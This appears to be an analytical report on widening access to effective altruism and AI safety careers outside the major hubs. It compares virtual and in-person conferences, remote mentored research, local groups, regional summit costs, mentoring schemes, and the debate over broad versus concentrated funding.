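At CEA's 2021 conference in London, people who attended in person made more than four times as many connections as those who attended online. The gap may have been even larger, since 74% of in-person attendees answered the survey but only 39% of virtual attendees did, and people who take part more are more likely to respond. But CEA had put little effort into the virtual side, and the people in London were too busy meeting each other to spend much time on video calls. CEA concluded that it should hold virtual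 and in-person conferences separately. It later estimated that virtual attendees make about half as many connections as in-person attendees, which is probably a better guide to what a well-run online event can achieve.

Online conferences almost certainly cost less per connection than in-person ones. At 2.4 connections per person, an online conference would have to cost more than about $154 per person, or about $405,000 for 2,630 people, before its connections cost more than those at an average EAGx in 2024. CEA hasn't published what EA Connect cost, but it has no venue or catering costs. In-person events can also have a low cost per connection. *Report and Data for EAGxAustralia 2023* gives a figure of $63, compared with an average of $152 for EAGx conferences in 2022.

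Cost per connection is a poor measure if a few connections matter much more than the rest. Evidence from 2020, when all of the Centre for Effective Altruism's conferences were online, is more encouraging. The Centre found that virtual attendees made fewer new connections but were about as likely to make at least one important one. It also reported that EAGxVirtual was much more successful at changing attendees' minds, especially those of first-timers, although fewer people made important connections there than at EAG London in 2019. These results may not hold today, because in 2020 senior people had no in-person conference to attend instead.

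*Online EAGs are underrated (FBB #11)* (gergo, 2025) argues that people get less from virtual conferences partly because they put less into them. Many attendees fill an in-person weekend with meetings but only watch a few talks at an online conference. If they booked as many calls, they could meet people from much further away, end unhelpful conversations early and move some meetings to the following week. gergo admits that it is harder to build trust on video and that senior people are probably less likely to come.

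Two people described different experiences of EA Connect. One found it more useful than the two in-person conferences they had attended, and thought they had also been much more useful to others there. The other wanted to book more meetings but saw fewer experienced people from major organisations, and some who were listed didn't seem to respond. The second person suggested that free registration attracts people who then don't find time to take part. A small refundable deposit might help, but it would bring back a financial barrier for people without a bank card.

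*EA Connect 2025* gives a fuller account by Kubů, a mathematical physicist in Madrid who attended the event while looking for a job. He used office hours to ask a speaker how to evaluate donations to AI governance, and pledged during the event to give 10% of his income. The career sessions helped him less. Speakers advised people to build a public profile, network and show initiative. Kubů thought this advice was clear but harder to follow for people with other strengths. He doesn't mention any introduction that led to work.

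CEA could test the objection at its next virtual conference. If more newcomers request mentor meetings than there are slots, it could assign the slots by lottery and, a year later, ask everyone who requested one what they are doing. That would show whether a short video call with a mentor affects what newcomers go on to do, but not how it compares with meeting in person.

### Remote mentored research

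The objection is much weaker for remote research programmes, where a newcomer can earn the kind of recommendation that employers trust without meeting the mentor in person. Half an hour a week with a mentor for 12 weeks adds up to six hours, about as long as fourteen conference meetings. The mentor also sees whether the participant finishes things, notices mistakes and responds well to criticism.

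SPAR and AI Safety Camp are part-time online programmes. SPAR pairs newcomers with mentors for research projects, while AI Safety Camp puts participants in small teams that each work on a project under a research lead. Participants can keep a job or stay on a degree course, and do not need to move or get a visa.

Remote programmes are more selective than online courses, but SPAR accepts a much larger share of its applicants than MATS does, especially among those who apply to many projects. A newcomer who can't move would usually do well to apply to several SPAR projects before trying a full-time fellowship.

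SPAR offers no stipend, so someone with a full-time job has to do the research in the evenings or at weekends. Remote mentors also can't introduce a participant to colleagues in person, but after three months they know enough to write a specific recommendation.

### What online access leaves in place

An online programme still requires a decent connection. A video call uses very roughly one gigabyte an hour, so the discussions in an eight-week course would use about 12 gigabytes. At an assumed price of $1 per gigabyte, that costs $12, or 2.4% of the monthly pay of a Nairobi graduate who earns $500 a month. This graduate can afford that, but a power cut could make them miss an entire 15-minute mentor meeting.

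English is also still a barrier. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *EA Virtual Program Application* offers groups that hold their discussions in Spanish, but most of their readings and videos are still in English. Translating the core readings once would help every later Spanish-speaking group. Recorded talks and suitably timed discussion groups can reduce the problem of time zones but not remove it.

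Taking part from home can be difficult. One parent found it emotionally harder to take time away from the children during EA Connect than at an in-person conference, because the children were in the same home. People also treat online events as easier to skip. Another attendee would have put more effort into EA Connect if it hadn't taken place the weekend before EAGxAmsterdam.

Many newcomers hesitate to contact strangers, even online. CEA gave this as its reason for featuring mentors who had said they were happy to help. In CEA's earlier conference data, first-time attendees made fewer connections than returning ones, perhaps because they requested fewer meetings or because others were less interested in meeting them. One person hesitated to apply to EAGxVirtual because they were free only on Sunday afternoon and thought attending might be a waste. Organisers can easily address that doubt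 by telling people that a single afternoon is enough, as CEA did for EA Connect, but it is harder to reassure newcomers that an experienced researcher wants to hear from them.

The hardest problem comes after the course, when graduates compete for research places. Suppose 1,000 people finish online courses and apply for 100 places. If the courses double their intake and nobody adds research places, the acceptance rate falls from 10% to 5%, and 1,900 people miss out instead of 900. The field may still gain, because mentors can choose from a larger group and some of the rejected applicants will use what they learned elsewhere. But an organiser who reports only the number of graduates won't notice that their chances have fallen.

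Course organisers could ease part of this by training strong graduates as facilitators. The courses need more facilitators, and graduates who have led a group for eight weeks have concrete experience to put on an application. Research places are harder to add because they depend on how many experienced people have time to mentor.

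## Local groups, regional conferences and mentoring

A newcomer can finish an online course without knowing anyone nearby who works on AI safety or has heard of effective altruism. Local groups, regional conferences and mentoring schemes try to connect newcomers with such people without requiring them to move to London or San Francisco.

### What a local group does

Students and other volunteers run most local groups, while some city and national groups have paid staff. An organiser advertises an introductory course, leads discussions, books rooms for socials and talks to members about their careers. Good organisers also know what each member should try next, such as attending an EAGx conference, applying for a small grant or emailing a particular researcher.

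A woman who worked in marketing went to a rationality workshop held by EA Netherlands, the Dutch national group, and then took its introductory course. Within months she had helped restart an AI safety group in Amsterdam, which she now co-directs. EA Netherlands picked this story to show the range of things members do, so it may not be typical.

Li and colleagues report that about 1,500 people came to introductory events in 2025 at groups in CEA's main support programme. About 700 people finished an introductory programme at these groups, and about 275 were highly engaged members. At groups in a separate programme for a few pilot universities, 638 people came to introductory events, 235 finished an introductory programme and 84 were highly engaged members. The number of people finishing rose by 122 from the previous year at the pilot groups, compared with about 50 at the other groups. CEA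 had just revived several of the pilot groups, including the one at Stanford, so some of this growth comes from a very low starting point.

### Who pays, and what happens when people or money go

EA Netherlands has two co-directors, who each work four days a week. They support about 16 local groups, 40 organisers and a shared office in Amsterdam. The organisation spent about €197,000 over its latest grant period. Of this, €135,000 went to staff and only €5,000 to support for other organisers, mostly for an annual retreat, so most of the local work depends on people the organisation doesn't pay.

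Most of the money for local groups and regional conferences comes from three programmes at the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA): community building grants, EAGx conference grants and the EA Infrastructure Fund. The fund only became part of CEA in July 2025. According to CEA's *Building sustainable momentum* (2026), it was in "maintenance mode" until CEA could hire someone to lead it. Groups can still apply to other funders, but CEA now controls most of the obvious sources.

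When an organiser leaves, the group can lose contacts, passwords and the knowledge of which members are looking for work. University organisers leave regularly because they graduate. Most Dutch university groups handed over to new boards successfully in 2025, perhaps partly because national staff could help. Paid organisers leave too. In the panel discussion *Community building in effective altruism*, one speaker said it was hard to keep people in these jobs because they usually want to work on the problems directly.

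A permanent organisation can make handovers easier. Until 2024, a new committee ran each Australian EAGx conference. EA Australia then took over, so organisers could keep the same files and accounts from year to year and buy equipment such as a badge printer.

The end of a grant can do more lasting damage. A Brazilian who ran a project for university students wrote in 2023 that many AI safety projects in low- and middle-income countries stopped or paused after FTX collapsed. Young people there more often help pay their family's bills, so they couldn't wait for funders to recover. Some projects got money months later, but by then their organizers had moved on.

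A funder could avoid some of these losses with a short bridging grant. Three months of staff costs at EA Netherlands would be about €34,000, assuming its grant period lasted a year. That is a lot to spend on a group the funder has decided to drop, but fairly little if the funder only needs more time to decide.

### How the Dutch course more than doubled

EA Netherlands had 36 people complete its introductory course in 2024 and 87 in 2025. It had rebuilt its website and hired two agencies, one for paid social media and one for general marketing. Instagram brought in almost none of the applicants in early 2024, but 57% to 73% of them by mid-2025.

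The share of participants who had heard of EA but never engaged with its ideas rose from 41% to 64%. This is good evidence that adverts can reach people who have no friends in the movement. But 54% of participants had a master's degree, so the adverts didn't reach a cross-section of Dutch society.

The two marketing contracts cost €18,000. If they caused all 51 extra completions, each one cost about €350, slightly less than the €387 that EAGxAmsterdam spent per attendee. Some of the 51 would probably have happened anyway, so the true cost per extra completion is probably higher.

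Participants also became less likely to recommend the course. Its net promoter score, the percentage who give 9 or 10 out of 10 minus the percentage who give 6 or less, fell from 62 in 2024 to 46 in 2025 and 38 in January 2026. Attendance was less reliable in the larger groups. Yet the share of participants who reported a significant increase in effective donations rose from 53% in 2023 to 75% in January 2026. EA Netherlands thinks the course may have a larger effect on people who are new to the ideas. That seems plausible, partly because people who already give to well-researched charities have less room to report an increase.

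Adverts seem to work less well for conferences. *EA Summit 2025 Paris retrospective* reports that the organisers of the one-day event spent €456 on LinkedIn and Instagram adverts, but no applicant said they had heard about it through an advert. Applications to EAGxAmsterdam rose from 570 to 906 after a professional campaign, and Herbert guesses that marketing caused about a third of the increase. Only about 2% of attendees who answered the survey question credited Instagram. Filling in a long form and paying about €120 is a much bigger commitment than responding to an advert for a free course.

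EA Netherlands found it harder than expected to reach professionals through events. It ran six events meant to bring in people from outside the movement, but judged that only one really did. That event, on women's empowerment, had 26 attendees, 54% of them new to EA. Partner organisations had invited people from their own networks. Three AI safety co-working days drew 44 people in total, of whom only 9% were new.

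EA Netherlands also paid an outside research group to interview 24 people who had been involved with it over the previous three or four years. The interviewers didn't know which organisation they were evaluating and didn't prompt people about its programmes, so interviewees had less reason to flatter it. From this study and an earlier one by CEA, EA Netherlands concluded that a sense of belonging, meeting in person and a shared workspace keep people involved. It now plans to put more effort into in-person activities, since its course is mostly online. The method is much better than a feedback form, but it can't show what these people would have done without the group.

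### What regional events cost

CEA supported three EA Summits in 2024 and nine in 2025. Their total attendance rose from 409 to 1,095, according to Li and colleagues, but average attendance fell slightly, from 136 to 122. Total attendance at EAGx conferences grew more slowly, by 13%, from 2,866 to 3,238.

The costs below are in US dollars and come from the organisers' own reports. The Brazilian, Nigerian and Chilean Summit reports don't separate travel support from their headline figures, so their rows are less comparable.

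| Event | Attendees | Cost per attendee | Without travel support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summit, São Paulo, 2024 | about 220 | $45 | Not separated |
| Summit, New Zealand, 2025 | about 70 | Not calculated | $80, also without organisers' pay |
| Summit, Abuja, 2024 | 136 | $180 | Not separated |
| Summit, Santiago, 2025 | 87 | $195 | Not separated |
| EAGxNigeria, 2025 | 290 | $431 | $212 |
| EAGxCDMX, Mexico City, 2025 | 182 | $664 | $442 |
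| EAGxAustralasia, 2025 | 242 | Not calculated | $452 |

At the São Paulo Summit, one of the pilots that the Centre for Effective Altruism supported, 62% of attendees were new to EA. The New Zealand summit cost little partly because its venue was free, according to *EANZ Summit 2025 Retrospective*. Even the most expensive event in the table cost less per person than EAG London 2025, which had a net cost of about $850 per person, although the accounting differs.

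Hutton and Loughhead (2025), in *EAGxAustralasia 2025 Retrospective*, compare their costs over three years, leaving out travel support. The last column is the cost per attendee multiplied by attendance.

| Year | Attendees | Cost per attendee, Australian dollars | Approximate total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 279 | $577 | $161,000 |
| 2024 | 259 | $655 | $170,000 |
| 2025 | 242 | $683 | $165,000 |

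The cost per person rose by 18%, mostly because fewer people attended, while the total hardly changed. If 279 people had come in 2025 for the same total, the cost would have been about $590 each. The figures may also change after the event. Loughhead, Hutton and colleagues first reported $749.50 for 2024 in *EAGxAustralasia 2024 public report*, and the later figure accounts for reclaimed sales tax, which probably explains part of the difference.

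Funding travel to a few large events leaves less money for holding many small ones. *EAGxCDMX 2025 retrospective* reports that attendance fell from 253 in 2024 to 182 in 2025, partly because CEA cut travel funding for the conference. About 50 people cancelled because they couldn't get enough money. The cut helped CEA fund a new conference in Brazil, *EAGxSãoPaulo 2025*, which the organisers planned for 300 people, so many Brazilians no longer needed an international flight. The Mexican organisers also moved most of their conference into Spanish (67% of talks), which would be harder to justify for an audience from all over Latin America.

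Fraud can make it harder to help people who can't pay for travel in advance. Hutton and Loughhead found several fake applications submitted to get travel money before the conference. Paying for flights directly would help real applicants just as much while leaving fraudsters much less to gain.

### What the events led to

EAGxNigeria admitted 443 of its 917 applicants. The organisers had planned for 200 people and turned many good applicants away because they ran out of space. This suggests that even a conference that cost much less than EAG could not meet demand in Nigeria. About three-quarters of those admitted lived in Nigeria and could attend without a visa.

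Survey respondents at EAGxNigeria reported almost 11 new connections each, about the same as at a large EAG. But the event app recorded only 422 confirmed one-on-one meetings, about three per attendee, compared with 12 or 13 at EAG London. Attendees may have arranged meetings without the app or met over meals, so the 11 connections may include many shorter conversations.

In the same survey, 89 people said they intended to apply for a course, fellowship or other short-term opportunity, and 43 intended to start a local or cause-specific group. They answered just after spending a weekend with enthusiasts, and the organisers haven't reported how many followed through. One student organiser left with practical advice for running a university group and a plan to learn technical AI safety.

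Some events led to new groups. India and Latin America held their first EAGx conferences in January 2023. In a comment on *Celebrating EAGxLatAm and EAGxIndia*, a student organiser from Chile describes meeting Chilean professionals in EA for the first time at the Latin American conference. Enough Chileans attended to start a national group. After the 2025 New Zealand Summit, people started an AI risk group and revived a dormant group in Auckland. *My first EA Summit* describes an attendee who had never met anyone else in EA from their own city, but met two at the Summit and planned a meetup with them.

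Local events can help people who live near each other meet, and this benefit doesn't depend on anyone getting a visa next year.

### AI safety work outside the hubs

The ILINA Program in Kenya introduces people to AI safety and also produces its own research, including the 2023 paper by Abungu and colleagues. The Cape Town fellowship has given newcomers research experience. Condor Camp in Brazil looked for talented university students who wanted to work on catastrophic risks, and shifted more towards AI safety in 2023.

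The Global South Network for Trustworthy AI is newer and much broader. Its founders launched it on 20 February 2026 at the India AI Impact Summit, as recorded in dig.watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026). They include the Indian research organisation Digital Futures Lab, a centre at IIT Madras, ITS Rio in Brazil and the Global Center for AI Governance. At the launch, they had brought these organisations together and announced five projects for the coming year:

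- Tests of AI models in several languages.
- A classification of gender-related harms, for use in a database of incidents.
- Guidance for governments that buy AI systems.
- Better evaluation methods, beginning with effects on labour markets.
- Tests of whether AI tools meet the needs of doctors and other health workers.

These were plans, so the launch gives little evidence of what the network can deliver. Balaraman Ravindran of IIT Madras warned that several similar networks were starting at once and would need to coordinate.

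The projects could still create jobs that suit newcomers outside the hubs. Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation cited a local phrase for a pregnant woman's waters breaking, which translates literally as "thrown away water". An AI system could miss the emergency. Someone who speaks the language and knows how local clinics work is better placed to write a test for such errors than a stronger programmer in San Francisco.

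It is less clear who would pay for this work. Amir Banifatemi, from the IT company Cognizant, said that companies don't build safety into their financial plans and face no penalty for being unsafe. If so, the network may depend on grants, and its staff could lose their funding, as the projects that closed after FTX's collapse did.

### Mentoring

Mentoring can help when a newcomer has a local group but nobody in it knows their field. Magnify Mentoring matches more experienced mentors with people from groups that are underrepresented in high-impact careers. Athena has offered research mentoring to women who want to work on technical AI safety. Both try to provide the introductions and frank advice that other people get from friends in the field.

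Mentoring schemes are hard to evaluate because they select motivated people, some of whom would have found relevant jobs anyway. As with mentor meetings at EA Connect, it would help to compare mentees with similar applicants who missed out only because no suitable mentor was free.

Regional conferences have tried a much cheaper version. For EAGxAustralasia 2025, Hutton and Loughhead added a question to the registration form that let people ask for a buddy with more or less experience, and one organiser matched the pairs by hand. About a third of registrants signed up, compared with about a tenth of attendees the year before, when signing up required a separate form.

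Feedback was positive overall, but many buddy pairs never met. Most people who explained why said that their buddy was ill or absent, or that they hadn't got in touch themselves. The organisers had left the pairs to arrange a time. A fixed half-hour slot on the first day would probably help, especially newcomers who are nervous about writing to a stranger.

The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Announcing EA Summits, a new CEA-supported local event series* proposes that about a quarter of attendees should be mentors, which means 30 established members at a Summit of 120 people. Organizers in a city with a large community can find that many easily, but those in a city with only five established members would have to bring in the rest at extra cost or connect newcomers to mentors online.

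### Should support be broad or concentrated?

In 2023 a community builder who had grown up in South Africa and lived in Boston for about seven years started a long discussion on the EA Forum about where to fund groups. The writer contrasted a broad strategy of spreading EA ideas as widely as possible, since talented people live everywhere, with a narrow strategy of looking for people who have, or are likely to gain, unusual influence. The narrow strategy therefore focuses on top universities and a few powerful cities.

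The writer came to favour the narrow strategy, partly out of guilt about how much their own career had cost. Flying someone from South Africa or India to a conference in the US or UK often cost about four times as much as bringing someone local, and organisers were far from running out of good recruits in the US and UK. The writer admitted having little evidence, and mainly wanted funders to say which strategy they were following.

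The travel costs are a better argument against flying people to the hubs than against funding groups elsewhere. The São Paulo Summit cost $45 per person, so the price of one $1,300 trip from Nairobi to London would cover about 29 places at the summit. Several commenters also thought the writer had misjudged their own value. One pointed out that moving costs are paid once, while the work can last a whole career. Another argued that if local candidates were so plentiful that the price of a flight could decide who was chosen, it would hardly be worth spending expensive staff time recruiting more of them.

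Supporters of a broad strategy also argued that some work needs local people. Someone in Japan is better placed to improve Japanese biosecurity than someone in Boston. A civil servant in a very small country may shape its vote in an international organisation, where that vote can count as much as a large country's. One commenter who strongly favoured the narrow strategy called this a very good point. Others worried that a movement drawn from a privileged minority would miss important problems or gradually come to serve its own interests.

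If the decisions that matter most for AI will be made in the next few years in Washington, Beijing and a handful of companies, a new student group in Lagos can probably do little to influence them. If those decisions will take decades, Nigeria could become much more powerful, and people who join now could be senior by then. Someone who expects very fast AI progress therefore has a good reason to concentrate AI safety money, but much less reason to concentrate money for global health.

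The first paid organiser in Nairobi may find several excellent people whom nobody else would have reached, while another organiser at Harvard may mostly meet students who already know about EA. One commenter wanted to keep funding Oxford and Harvard but put Delhi and Nairobi ahead of less influential British universities. That seems better than funding only elite universities or only places with little EA presence. CEA does some of both. It prioritises its pilot universities even when they add few people to its totals, and it looks for Summit organisers in places where it has never held an event.

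### When the jobs are somewhere else

A successful group can make its members want jobs that don't exist where they live. The lack of local jobs was the highest-rated barrier in the survey of Australia and New Zealand, and it is probably worse in many poorer countries. At EAGxNigeria, 53 survey respondents intended to apply for a full-time role because of the conference, but its opportunity board listed only 20 opportunities of any kind. They could also apply for remote jobs, but they would have to compete with applicants from elsewhere.

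According to CEA's announcement of the Summits, some groups help members join organisations elsewhere, either remotely or by moving, while others try to keep people and build local organisations. Moving is often best for the person who gets the job, but the group may lose its best organiser, and the member may not end up doing what the group hoped. The Brazilian field-builder knew of people who had left poorer countries for AI safety fellowships and then gone to AI companies to make models more capable. The most talented members might also have found jobs abroad without a group's help.

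Building local organisations takes longer and needs steady funding, but a shared office can help in the meantime. A mathematics graduate in the Netherlands found an AI safety internship through a WhatsApp group connected to EA Netherlands, and his work as an intern led to a full-time research job. He said he probably wouldn't have changed fields without the community and its office, because there were few junior AI safety jobs in the country.

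Groups should tell newcomers how many relevant jobs exist nearby before encouraging them to leave a secure career. They can also favour skills that local employers already want. A graduate in Lagos who learns to test AI systems could work for a bank or a hospital if no safety organisation is hiring, and apply again later with some experience.
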